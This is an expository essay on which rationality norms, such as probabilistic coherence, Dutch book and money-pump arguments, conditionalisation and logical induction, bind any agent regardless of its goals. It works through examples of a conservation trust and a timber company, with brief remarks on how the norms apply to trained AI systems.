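# Which rationality norms bind any agent regardless of its goals

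## What it means for a norm to hold whatever an agent wants

A goal-independent norm is a requirement that an agent has reason to meet whatever its final goals are, meaning the things it wants for their own sake. Most advice depends on the agent's goals. "Save for retirement", for example, is good advice only for someone who will want money later. But philosophers and economists often present the norms of rationality as binding on everyone, and some AI researchers extend them to any sufficiently capable machine. These include norms for belief, such as the rule that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and norms for choice, such as the rule that preferences should not be circular.

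Suppose a conservation trust wants a forest to stand and a timber company wants to cut it down, so that almost anything that helps one hurts the other. Suppose also that each is 60 percent sure that fire will break out in the forest this summer, and 60 percent sure that it won't. Each would then consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if there is a fire, and the same for a ticket that pays a dollar if there isn't. If each buys both tickets, it spends $1.20 and collects one dollar, which leaves the trust 20 cents less for rangers and the company 20 cents less for saws. The argument that both have made the same mistake depends on only one fact about their goals, that both have a use for money.

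### The vocabulary

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an agent as an entity capable of deliberation and action, such as the trust. A goal is a state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about, such as a standing forest. A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1. The trust's credence in a fire was 0.6. A preference compares options, as when the trust prefers saving half the forest to saving none. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a given probability. For the trust, a lawsuit with a 0.75 chance of saving the whole forest and a 0.25 chance of losing every tree is a lottery.

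Utility is a number that measures how desirable an outcome is to a particular agent. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to derive these numbers from preferences over lotteries. We can assign 0 to the worst outcome, no forest, and 1 to the best, the whole forest. The expected utility of the lawsuit is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. If the trust is indifferent between the lawsuit and a settlement that saves half the forest for certain, then half the forest also has a utility of 0.75 for the trust.

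The endpoints 0 and 1 were arbitrary. On a scale from 1 to 5, the settlement would get a 4, and the trust would choose exactly as before. For the same reason, nobody can tell whether the trust or the company cares more by comparing their utilities. A norm meant for every agent therefore has to measure failure on each agent's own scale, which is what philosophers mean when they call an agent worse off "by its own lights".

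### Consistency among attitudes

*Structural Rationality* (Benjamin Kiesewetter and Alex Worsnip, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "irrational". Someone who bets their life savings on a horse race or believes in astrology ignores strong reasons, which philosophers call a failure of substantive rationality. Someone who intends to go to medical school and believes that this requires taking the entrance exam, but does not intend to take it, has attitudes that don't fit together, which is a failure of structural rationality, or coherence.

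An observer can see what is wrong with the would-be medical student without knowing whether medicine is a good career for them, but needs a view about what is worth risking to criticise the gambler. Norms of coherence are therefore the natural candidates for goal-independence, since an observer can apply them without first judging anyone's goals. Kiesewetter and Worsnip count circular preferences among the plausible violations, along with credences that break the probability laws, such as 0.6 in a claim and 0.41 in its negation. They regard conditionalisation as more controversial. Under this rule, an agent that learns E should set its new credence in H to its old credence in H given E. The rule relates attitudes held at different times, and some philosophers think coherence applies only to attitudes held at the same time.

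Coherence requires less than it may seem to. If an agent's evidence permits a credence of either 0.60 or 0.61 in some claim, and so either 0.40 or 0.39 in its negation, coherence rules out only the mismatched pairs, such as 0.61 with 0.40. Coherence also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a perfectly coherent forecaster can be wrong about nearly everything. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) points out that the sure loss that incoherent valuations allow is no evidence that a model's predictions are inaccurate. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, is a different kind of norm because whether a forecaster meets it depends on the world as well as on the forecaster's other attitudes.

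### Three claims that come apart

People who argue about rational agents, and especially about AI, tend to run together three claims about a property such as having coherent preferences:

- rationality requires the property;
- the property serves almost any goal;
- training will produce the property in an AI system.

Rationality can require something useless. In *Reasons and rationality*, Broome imagines an evil demon who will destroy the world unless you hold some contradictory beliefs. It would be better to hold them if you can, but you would then be less than fully rational. Consistency serves almost no goal in that world, and a training process that graded systems the way the demon does would train consistency out of them.

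Money is useful for almost any goal, but being poor does not make anyone irrational, and training does not give a system money. Training can also produce traits that rationality does not require and that do not help with most goals. For example, a language model trained on American text will write "color".

The gap matters most when someone uses a norm to predict how a machine will behave. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives two separate reasons to expect agents to maximise expected utility. One is that theorems derive this behaviour from axioms about preference, and the other is that competition may select for it over time. The theorems could be correct even if there were no such competition.

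### How the arguments work

Most arguments for these norms have the same structure. The arguer supposes that an agent breaks the norm but is otherwise rational, and adds a bridging assumption that connects the agent's attitudes to its choices. For example, the agent will buy a bet at the price its credence makes fair, or trade one option for another it prefers. The arguer then describes a situation in which these choices leave the agent worse off by its own standards than it had to be. The two tickets are a small Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The equivalent for preferences is a money pump, a series of offers through which an agent pays for what it could have kept for free.

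In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the agent must know the whole set-up in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality. The loss need not be money, but it must leave the agent worse off in some respect it cares about. Agents who obey the norm must be able to avoid the loss, since otherwise it would count against every agent. The argument is directed at the structure of the agent's preferences. The choice that starts the loss may be sensible for an agent with those preferences, and that is what is supposed to be wrong with having them.

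It is less clear why such a loss should show that the agent is irrational now. The exploiter often needs full knowledge of the agent's mind, and will almost certainly never appear. Many philosophers, including David Lewis, therefore treat vulnerability to sure loss as a symptom of irrationality, not its cause. This reading avoids the objection that the arguments are about imaginary bookmakers, but its defenders must then explain what is wrong with the underlying condition.

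### Whether coherence gives an agent reasons

Broome distinguishes two senses of "normative". A norm can set a standard of correctness, or it can give people reasons. Fashion is normative in the first sense. It prescribes that men not wear bell-bottom trousers, but it doesn't follow that a man has any reason not to wear them. Coherence clearly sets a standard too. In the 2005 article "Why Be Rational?", Niko Kolodny asked whether it also gives people reasons, and concluded that there are no reasons to comply with rational requirements in general.

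One worry is that if agents have reason to be coherent, they can gain reasons for action too easily. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. If coherence gives her a reason to intend whatever she believes she ought to do, she gains a reason to intend extinction just by adopting a crazy belief. Defenders reply that coherence forbids only having the belief without the intention, so Ava can comply by dropping the belief. Joseph Raz objected that forming the intention is also an effective way to comply, so if reasons carry over to every effective means, Ava still has some reason to form it. Some philosophers reject that principle about means. Kolodny challenged the defenders' reply itself by denying that all rational requirements forbid only combinations of attitudes.

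Philosophers have proposed that agents have reason to be coherent because coherence is necessary for being an agent at all, for governing oneself, or for being intelligible to others. Any such proposal has to show both that coherence is necessary for the thing in question and that every agent has reason to want that thing. Kiesewetter and Worsnip judge that none has clearly managed both. The second requirement raises the problem of goals again, because the appeal to intelligibility gives no reason to an agent that doesn't care whether others can interpret it. The burden may be a little lighter than Kolodny's title suggests, because, as Kiesewetter and Worsnip (2023) observe in *Notes to Structural Rationality*, a defender needs only some reason for each response that coherence requires, not the same reason every time.

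Kolodny also had to explain why incoherence looks like a failing if nobody has a reason to avoid it. He answered that when rationality requires someone to do something, that person already believes there is conclusive reason to do it, so the requirement feels to them like a reason. This explains Ava's case well, but it works less well for inconsistent beliefs, which need not include any belief about reasons. The same seems true of the two 0.6 credences about fire.

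Broome is the best-known philosopher on the other side, though his position is guarded. Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, looked for a satisfactory argument that rational requirements give people reasons and found none. In particular, he rejected the idea that they do so by helping people achieve what they ought to achieve. In the *Précis* (2015) of his book *Rationality Through Reasoning*, he reports that he believes rationality is normative but cannot demonstrate it. He defends without reservation the claim that coherence is something over and above responding well to reasons. Suppose your reasons for going to Paris neither outweigh nor are outweighed by your reasons for staying. You might intend both to go and not to go, and having both intentions might even help by getting you to prepare for both. Broome thinks you have then responded correctly to your reasons but are still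 not fully rational. Kolodny would give up the claim that contradictory intentions are always irrational, a move Broome calls a desperate expedient.

Worsnip goes further than Broome. He argues that incoherence gives people a reason to rule out incoherent combinations when they deliberate. Jonathan Way (2022), in a review of Worsnip's *Fitting Things Together*, thinks ordinary facts may be enough to rule them out. For example, if I can't get to a conference in Auckland without flying, that fact already explains why I don't consider going without flying, and coherence adds nothing to the explanation.

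Nobody has yet produced a reason to be coherent that clearly holds for every agent and doesn't assume that coherence matters. Avoiding a loss can be a reason, but only for agents that care about what they would lose and are in circumstances where they might lose it. The trust, for example, has a reason to repair its credences even if coherence has no weight of its own, because it stands to lose 20 cents. Such a reason also doesn't show that the agent's goal is a good one. In Stephen Darwall's example, as adapted by Kiesewetter and Worsnip, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that means using a cleaver. If Jo doesn't intend to use the cleaver, she fails by her own standards, but it hardly follows that she had a good reason to use it. An argument from loss gives an agent a "reason" only in this modest sense, relative to what the agent cares about.

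### Three questions to put to every norm

If the case for a norm rests on what breaking it costs, then its reach depends on the answers to three questions:

1. Does breaking the norm cost the agent something by its own lights?
2. What does the argument assume about the agent's goals?
3. Would training expose the cost?

A loss counts in favor of a norm only if the agent itself would regard it as a loss and an agent with the same goals could have avoided it by following the norm. A loss that every agent suffers, whether or not it follows the norm, is no argument for that norm.

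Assumptions about goals are easy to miss because most examples use money, which most readers like. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) restricts coherence arguments to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart. In its example, an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, and pays a little at each trade until it has the fruit it started with and less money. The agent is worse off if it cares about fruit and money. But preferences can also range over actions and whole histories, as *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* stresses, and an agent that wanted to live through exactly this sequence of trades has lost nothing. Gustafsson replies that if any difference between outcomes may count, no sequence of choices could ever be irrational. He would treat two outcomes as the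 same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. This keeps the norm from becoming empty by limiting what a rational agent may care about, although the norm was supposed to hold whatever an agent cares about.

Training changes a system only where the system's behaviour affects its score. A proof that some set of bets would ruin an agent shows little about how much the agent will lose in practice, because, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) notes, one can make the loss as large as one likes by multiplying all the stakes. If no bookmaker ever appears in training, the flaw those bets exploit may not lower the system's score. Other kinds of training would penalise the same flaw at once. Suppose the trust's forecaster has to state one probability for fire and another for no fire, and its penalty is the sum of the two squared errors. Answering 0.6 and 0.6 gives a penalty of 0.52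 whether or not the forest burns, while answering 0.5 and 0.5 would have given 0.50.

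## Why degrees of belief should obey the probability laws

The trust and the timber company each lost 20 cents because their credences in fire and in no fire added up to 1.2, when the laws of probability require them to add up to 1. Probabilism is the view that every rational agent's credences should obey these laws. Its best-known defence is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Ramsey and to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the laws as three axioms:

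1. No credence is below 0.
2. The credence in a tautology, such as "there will be a fire or there won't", is 1.
3. If two claims can't both be true, the credence in "one or the other" is the sum of the credences in each.

Suppose the trust now has a credence of 0.6 in a fire and 0.5 in no fire. By axiom 3 its credence in "fire or no fire" should be 1.1, and by axiom 2 it should be 1. If the trust pays what it considers a fair price for each ticket, it spends $1.10 on two tickets that together pay $1. If its credences were too low instead, say 0.5 and 0.4, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from the trust for $0.90, and the trust would owe $1 whether or not there was a fire.

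Every violation of the axioms allows a similar trick. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.2 that the summer's first fire will start in June, 0.3 that it will start in July, and 0.4 that it will start in one month or the other. A bookmaker sells the agent the June and July tickets for a total of 50 cents and buys a "June or July" ticket from the agent for 40 cents. The payouts cancel in every case, so the agent loses 10 cents.

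### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti proved that credences in a finite list of claims avoid sure loss if and only if they obey the axioms, meaning that some probability function agrees with all of them (Andrews 2026, *Revealed Rationality*). The argument for probabilism needs both directions, because agents who obey the axioms must be able to avoid the loss. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved in 1955 that such agents do avoid it, at least on any finite set of bets at their own prices.

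*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) presents a geometrical proof, due to de Finetti, that covers both directions. An agent's credences in n claims are represented as a point in n-dimensional space. Each possible world is also a point, with a 1 for every claim that is true there and a 0 for every claim that is false. For fire and no fire, the worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the trust's credences are (0.6, 0.5). The weighted averages of the worlds form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In this example, the set is the line segment between the two worlds. An agent's credences obey the axioms exactly when they lie in this set, because the weights are probabilities of the different worlds.

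A book of bets assigns a stake to each claim, with a negative stake if the agent sells the bet. If the agent's credences lie inside the set, the price it pays for any book is a weighted average of what the book pays in the different worlds. An average can't be higher than every number in it, so the agent at least breaks even in at least one world.

If the credences lie outside the set, find the point of the set nearest to them. For the trust, this is (0.55, 0.45). A flat wall between the two points, at right angles to the line joining them, has the credences on one side and every possible world on the other. The direction of that line gives the stakes. The trust's credences of (0.6, 0.5) exceed the nearest point by 0.05 in each coordinate, so the trust should be sold equal amounts of both tickets. With one-dollar tickets, it loses the 10 cents found above.

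If an agent's degrees of belief in finitely many claims break the probability laws, some set of bets that the agent considers fair guarantees a loss of at least some fixed positive amount. When the agent estimates quantities that have infinitely many possible values, a sure loss can lack such a minimum. According to *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018), de Finetti counted only losses that stay above some fixed amount in this setting, because he saw no practical gain in avoiding a sure loss that could be arbitrarily small.

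### How incoherent an agent is

Because the size of a loss depends on the stakes, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, cap the total stake at one unit and look for the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee. Let pᵢ be the agent's credence in claim i and bᵢ the bettor's stake on it, and let wᵢ be 1 if the claim is true in world w and 0 if it is false. The bettor chooses the stakes to make t as large as possible, subject to two conditions:

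- b₁(w₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(wₙ − pₙ) ≥ t in every possible world w;
- |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely. The bettor does best against the trust by selling half a unit of each ticket. It collects 55 cents and pays out 50, a guaranteed profit of 5 cents per dollar staked.

The same number measures how far the trust is from coherence. To become coherent, the trust must lower two credences by a total of 0.1, and lowering each by 0.05 keeps the largest change as small as possible. In general, the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked equals the smallest x such that the agent could become coherent without changing any credence by more than x. If a coherent forecaster is within 0.05 of the trust on every claim, then by that forecaster's credences no bet at the trust's prices has an expected profit above 5 cents per dollar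 staked, so no bettor can guarantee more than that. A bettor can always reach this limit because, by the minimax theorem, the stakes and the probabilities can be chosen in either order without changing the result.

In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a language model forecast a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in a neighbouring range, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The last figure should equal the sum of the first two, but it is 0.0334 higher. A bettor has to spread its stake over all three claims to exploit this, so it can guarantee a profit of only a third of the discrepancy, about 1.1 cents per dollar.

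### What the argument assumes about the agent

The theorem yields a norm only if we assume that credences determine fair prices, and they don't always. Someone who knows that a sentence is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but not which, might be 50 percent confident in it and still know that 50 cents is not a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it is true.

Brian Hedden found a different problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. The usual calculation of a fair price weights the possible gain by the credence in a claim, and the possible loss by 1 minus that credence. This assumes that the credence in the claim's negation is 1 minus the credence in the claim, which is part of what the argument was supposed to prove. If the trust instead weights the loss on a fire ticket by its actual credence in no fire, a price of x is fair when 0.6(1 − x) = 0.5x, so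 x is about 55 cents. By the same method, a fair price for the no-fire ticket is about 45 cents. The trust would pay a dollar for the pair and lose nothing, although its credences are still incoherent.

The argument also assumes that bets that are fair individually are also fair together, which is known as the package principle. Someone who has four dollars and needs two for the bus home might accept either of two wagers that cost two dollars each, but not both, because then they might have to walk. The trust might likewise refuse to pay $1.10 for both tickets once it considers them together.

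A closely related assumption is that value is linear in the stakes, so that the second dollar matters as much as the first. The trust won't pay $60,000 for a 60 percent chance of $100,000 if losing that money would bankrupt it. De Finetti dealt with this by keeping the stakes small, but Ramsey had already noticed that people may not bother with trifles, so the stakes can't be too small either. Philosophers often switch from dollars to units of utility, which removes the problem by definition. But this assumes that the agent should value a gamble at its expected utility, which is a separate norm that needs its own defence.

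Finally, there must be some good, not necessarily money, that the agent can give up and would rather have more of. Whether there is one depends partly on the agent's goals.

### Three agents that might escape

An agent that refuses all bets can still suffer the sure loss of a Dutch book, because ordinary decisions can have the same structure as bets. Suppose a firefighting contract costs $60,000 and would save the trust $100,000 in replanting if there is a fire. A campsite costs $50,000 and would bring in $100,000 if there isn't. By the trust's credences, each project breaks even in expectation, so it might take on both. It would then spend $110,000 to get $100,000 back, whether or not there is a fire. This loss requires an unlucky pair of opportunities, however, and an agent that never acts on its opinions loses nothing unless it cares about accuracy for its own sake. Another family of arguments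 for the same laws starts from that concern for accuracy.

Some agents want nothing that anyone could stake, such as an agent whose only wish is that a distant comet miss a distant moon, and which can't affect either. A bookmaker can take nothing it cares about, so the Dutch book gives it no reason to be coherent. AI Impacts restricts coherence arguments to creatures whose own choices might thwart their preferences, which excludes this agent. But few agents are like this, and even an agent with a single all-or-nothing goal can be exploited. If the trust cared only about saving the forest, a bookmaker could offer it tickets bought and redeemed with chances of winning the lawsuit. The trust would give up 1.1 percentage points of its chance of winning for tickets that are certain to return only one.

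An agent with separate buying and selling prices is a more serious challenge, because it may want money as much as anyone. Suppose the trust will buy the fire ticket for at most 50 cents and sell it for at least 70, and its prices for the no-fire ticket are 30 and 50 cents. It would pay at most 80 cents for the pair and demand at least $1.20, so neither trade can hurt it. Philosophers call credences like these imprecise, because they cover a range instead of a single number. There is also an everyday reason for two prices. Darrell Rowbottom points out that the seller of a bet holds the buyer's money until the bet is settled.

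*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) restates Peter Walley's theorem that such agents avoid sure loss exactly when at least one coherent set of credences fits between their prices. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 fit between the trust's prices. If the ranges were 55 to 65 cents for fire and 50 to 60 cents for no fire, no coherent credences would fit, and the trust would pay $1.05 for the pair.

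De Finetti got a single credence for each claim by requiring the agent to take either side of every bet at the same price. *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events* (2021) explains why this works. If a bookmaker posts prices with a margin in his own favour, a gambler can take the other side and inflict a sure loss on him. The rule may also prevent the bookmaker from making a profit, which is presumably why real bookmakers don't adopt it. *Dutch Books and Combinatorial Games* (2009) considers one-sided bets in a setting that allows infinitely small payoffs, and arrives at a convex set of probability functions instead of a single one.

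So wanting to avoid sure losses gives an agent no reason to have precise credences. But imprecise credences can lead it to pass up a sure gain. If someone offered the trust the fire ticket for 55 cents and the no-fire ticket for 35, it would turn down both, since each costs more than the trust's buying price for it. Together the tickets would have cost 90 cents and paid a dollar whether or not there was a fire. The trust can avoid this mistake by pricing the pair as well as the separate tickets, without settling on a precise credence in fire.

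### Guaranteed gains and inconsistent valuations

Alan Hájek noticed that incoherence can also guarantee a gain. A generous bookmaker could buy both tickets from the trust for $1.10, and the trust would pay out only $1. If the chance of a sure loss is a reason to obey the probability laws, the chance of a sure gain looks like an equally good reason to break them. Hájek called this the "Czech Book" argument.

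He also found a way to repair the original argument, which is to assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. A coherent agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 will then sell the two tickets for 60 and 50 cents and make the same 10 cents as the trust. Coherent agents can therefore make sure gains too, but only incoherent agents are open to sure losses, so the two arguments are no longer symmetrical. The repair doesn't show that incoherence will make any particular agent poorer, because that still depends on who offers the bets. Bookmakers who want to make money will choose bets that together lose the agent money, but an agent surrounded by generous bookmakers might profit from its incoherence.

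Sure gains are not a problem for those who treat a sure loss as only a symptom of irrationality. Brian Skyrms finds this view in Ramsey, who wrote that the choices of someone who broke the probability laws would depend on how the options were presented. The trust values the two tickets at $1.10 when they come separately, but it would value a guaranteed dollar at $1. The Dutch book reveals this inconsistency, which exists even if no one offers a bet. Brad Armendt calls it "divided-mind" inconsistency because the agent gives two conflicting evaluations of the same option.

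The diagnosis doesn't fit every violation. Someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may be less than certain of it. This violates the version of axiom 2 that covers all logical truths, but the person need not be evaluating anything in two ways. The diagnosis also still relies on the package principle, because two separate tickets count as "the same option" as a guaranteed dollar only if the value of the pair is the sum of the tickets' values.

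In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), David Christensen tried to locate the fault in the beliefs alone. He began with an analogy to ordinary logic. Believing that it will rain while disbelieving that it will rain or snow is a mistake, and being more confident of rain than of rain or snow looks like the same mistake applied to degrees of belief. In his account, an agent's credences "sanction" certain bets as fair, and incoherent credences sanction bets that can't all be fair. To deal with the package principle, he later restricted the argument to "simple agents", who value only money and value it linearly. He argued that if incoherent beliefs are defective in a simple agent, the same beliefs are defective in anyone.

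The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects that last step. The simple agent's beliefs sanction a losing set of bets only in combination with its preferences, and the same beliefs might be harmless in an agent that wants other things. The argument still supports the claim that if an agent uses its credences to evaluate options in the standard way, incoherent credences make its system of evaluation self-defeating. This holds whatever goods the agent wants, so it comes close to a goal-independent norm. But it gives no grounds for criticising an agent whose credences don't guide its choices in that way.

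### Agents that don't know all of logic

Even an agent that meets every assumption can find it hard to check whether its credences are coherent. The linear program is quick to solve relative to the number of claims and possible worlds, but each new independent claim doubles the number of worlds, so thirty such claims allow more than a billion. Dragonevskiy notes that checking a set of credences for full coherence is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no method for solving NP-complete problems stays fast as the problems grow.

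The probability laws also require more knowledge than any real agent has. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. Under the laws, an agent can't be less confident in a claim than in something that implies it, so a coherent agent must be as sure of this digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the agent must be equally sure that it is false. A sensible person who hasn't calculated the digit would give the claim a probability of 10 percent, and a bookmaker who has calculated it could offer them bets they are certain to lose. Ellery Eells observed that the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't. To be safe from every Dutch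 book, an agent would have to be logically omniscient, which means knowing every logical truth.

Under Gustafsson's condition that the exploiter must not know more than the agent, this kind of loss would not show that the agent is irrational. But the condition doesn't provide a norm for uncertainty about mathematics, and some ways of being unsure are clearly better than others. For example, it would be strange to be 99 percent sure that the digit is a 7.

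*Logical Induction* (2016) replaces the demand for perfect safety with a weaker one. Each day the agent posts prices for mathematical sentences, and anyone may buy or sell shares at those prices. A share is worth a dollar if its sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A slow process of deduction keeps adding to a list of proved theorems. A trader is a rule that sets each day's orders based on the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

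Each day, a trader's holdings have a value in every world that the proofs so far have not ruled out. The trader exploits the agent if these values never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit, which means it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An agent is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose an agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof takes 100 days to appear, the trader never risks more than about $50, and afterwards it gains 50 cents a day forever. An agent that raised its price to a dollar when the proof appeared would lose only a limited sum and pass this test. Logical inductors can therefore be ignorant for a while, but they can't keep making a mistake that an efficient trader could detect.

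Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard for any such process of deduction. They require traders to adjust their orders gradually as prices change. Without this rule, a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents could not have a stable price, since traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more.

Several familiar norms follow from this one criterion. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so prices must converge. The limiting prices obey the probability laws, for much the same reason as in de Finetti's theorem. Logical inductors also learn to anticipate proofs. When a simple procedure generates theorems with very long proofs, the theorems' prices approach a dollar well before the proofs arrive, because otherwise a trader who spotted the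 pattern could profit by buying shares and waiting. And if there is no quick way to predict the digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for large n, whereas full coherence would require a price of either zero or a dollar.

These guarantees hold only in the long run. On any particular day a logical inductor may be badly incoherent, and the known bounds on how quickly it improves are poor. Its inventors call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". The criterion also relaxes only what the agent must know. It still assumes that the agent trades at its own prices, that the values of its trades add up, and that it cares about unlimited losses.

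## How beliefs should change with evidence

The probability laws apply only to an agent's credences at a single time, so an agent could be certain of a fire on Monday and certain of no fire on Tuesday, with no news in between, without violating them. Conditionalisation is the usual proposal for how credences at different times should be related. Under this rule, when an agent learns E and nothing more, its new credence in H should equal its old credence in "H and E" divided by its old credence in E.

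Suppose the trust has repaired its credences, and on 1 June its credence that the month will be dry is 0.5. Its credence that June will be dry and a fire will follow later in the summer is 0.3, so its credence in a fire given a dry June is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Its credence in a fire given a wet June is 0.2, which makes its overall credence in a fire 0.4. If June turns out dry, the trust should raise its credence in a fire from 0.4 to 0.6.

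### A Dutch book over time

Suppose the trust plans to move to 0.7 instead. David Lewis worked out how a bookmaker who knows of such a plan can profit from it. In *Why conditionalize?*, Lewis recalls writing the argument as a course handout in 1972. He thought it was well known but couldn't find it in print, so he reconstructed it. Paul Teller published it the following year and credited Lewis.

On 1 June the bookmaker makes two bets with the trust:

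- It buys a ticket from the trust for 60 cents. The ticket pays $1 if a fire follows a dry June, and if June is wet the trust refunds the 60 cents.
- It sells the trust a ticket for 5 cents that pays 10 cents if June is dry.

If June is dry, the bookmaker returns on 1 July and sells the trust a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if there is a fire. The trust considers each bet fair when it makes it. Its gains and losses in cents are:

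| | Dry June, fire | Dry June, no fire | Wet June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable fire ticket, sold for 60 | −40 | +60 | 0 |
| Side bet on a dry June, bought for 5 | +5 | +5 | −5 |
| Fire ticket bought in July for 70 | +30 | −70 | no bet |
| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 |

After a dry June, the trust buys back for 70 cents what it sold for 60. Without the side bet, it would lose 10 cents after a dry June and nothing after a wet one. The side bet spreads the loss evenly, so the bookmaker gains 5 cents either way. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, gives the general formula for the guaranteed gain, which is the agent's credence in E multiplied by the gap between the planned credence and the conditional one. Here that is 0.5 × 0.1. If the trust planned to move to 0.5, the bookmaker would take the other side of every bet.

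An agent that conditionalises can't be led into a guaranteed loss this way. Its July credences are its June credences conditional on what it has learned since, so any bet it will consider fair in July is also fair by its June credences. The whole series of bets therefore has an expected payoff of zero by those credences, which would be impossible if every outcome were a loss. Brian Skyrms proved this converse in 1987.

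Lewis assumed that the trust and the bookmaker both learn the truth about June. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, points out that real agents can become certain of something false. Suppose a faulty rain gauge convinces both parties that a wet June was dry. The bookmaker sells the July ticket, a fire breaks out, and the trust ends up 25 cents ahead. Rescorla fixes the set of bets by making the July bet refundable too, and having the bookmaker offer it whatever both parties believe about June. The trust then loses 5 cents in every case, even when both are mistaken.

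### Plans and changes of mind

The bookmaker has to know on 1 June whether the trust will end up above or below 0.6, because that determines whether to buy or sell the refundable ticket. If the trust has no plan and happens to be at 0.7 in July, nobody could have known which side to take. *Dutch book arguments and consistency* likewise finds that agents who choose new credences once the evidence is in are not exposed to a sure loss, however they choose them, but that anyone who follows a fixed rule other than conditionalisation faces a guaranteed loss. A bookmaker who foresaw an unplanned shift would also know more than the trust does, which Gustafsson's conditions rule out.

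*The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) proves that any sequence of forecasts, followed by any outcomes, could have come from someone who conditionalised on extra information along the way. So an observer who sees only a series of forecasts can't show that the forecaster failed to conditionalise, and by the time the whole sequence is known, it is too late to bet against it.

An agent could escape Lewis's bookmaker by never settling on a rule, or by keeping its rule secret. *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2021) credits this observation to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, and suggests that well-run laboratories announce their rules anyway. A computer model often can't avoid the bookmaker in these ways, since anyone with a copy can feed it hypothetical data and see how its predictions change. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* calculates how much a bettor can win from such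 a model when its liability is limited. Let D be the distance between the model's current forecast and the average of the forecasts it expects to make after updating. The largest sure loss is D/(1 + D) of the model's initial wealth. If the trust plans to move to 0.7 after a dry June and 0.2 after a wet one, its average future credence in a fire is 0.45, against 0.4 today. So D is 0.05, and the trust can lose about 4.8 percent of its money. Comparing averages can miss errors that cancel out. A plan to move to 0.7 or 0.1 also averages 0.4, yet the three bets in the table would still work against it.

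### The reflection principle

In 1984 van Fraassen used bets of the same kind to defend a further requirement, the reflection principle, which says that an agent's credence in H, supposing that its future credence in H will be r, should be r. Today's credence should therefore be the average of the credences the agent might have later, weighted by how likely it considers each. If an agent breaks the principle, the bookmaker uses the same arithmetic as before, but replaces the bet on "June will be dry" with one on "the agent's credence will be r".

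The Reflection principle gives bad advice to anyone who expects their judgement or memory to fail. In an example that Briggs takes from David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection would require someone who is certain they will take LSQ tonight to be 99 percent confident now that they can fly. In another example, by William Talbott, a diner eating spaghetti knows that they will later forget the meal and remember only that they have spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection would require them to be only 10 percent confident, during the meal, that they are eating spaghetti. Van Fraassen (1995) compared most of the critics' cases to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the sirens. He also offered a new defence of the principle that did not rely on Dutch books.

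If a Dutch book can support a principle this implausible, Lewis's argument may be no better. Christensen rejected both arguments. Suppose a bookmaker buys a fire ticket from the trust for 60 cents and sells one to the timber company, which has different credences, for 70. The bookmaker makes 10 cents from their disagreement, but nobody would call either of them irrational for disagreeing. Christensen thought that an agent's credences at different times, like those of two people, need not agree.

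Briggs replies that agents have to reason and plan over time, so a person's earlier and later beliefs should cohere better than two strangers' beliefs do. People may change their minds, but they shouldn't plan to do so in a way that looks senseless by their current beliefs. This seems right about plans. In June, the trust has both the conditional credence of 0.6 and the plan to adopt 0.7, so the two already conflict within one agent.

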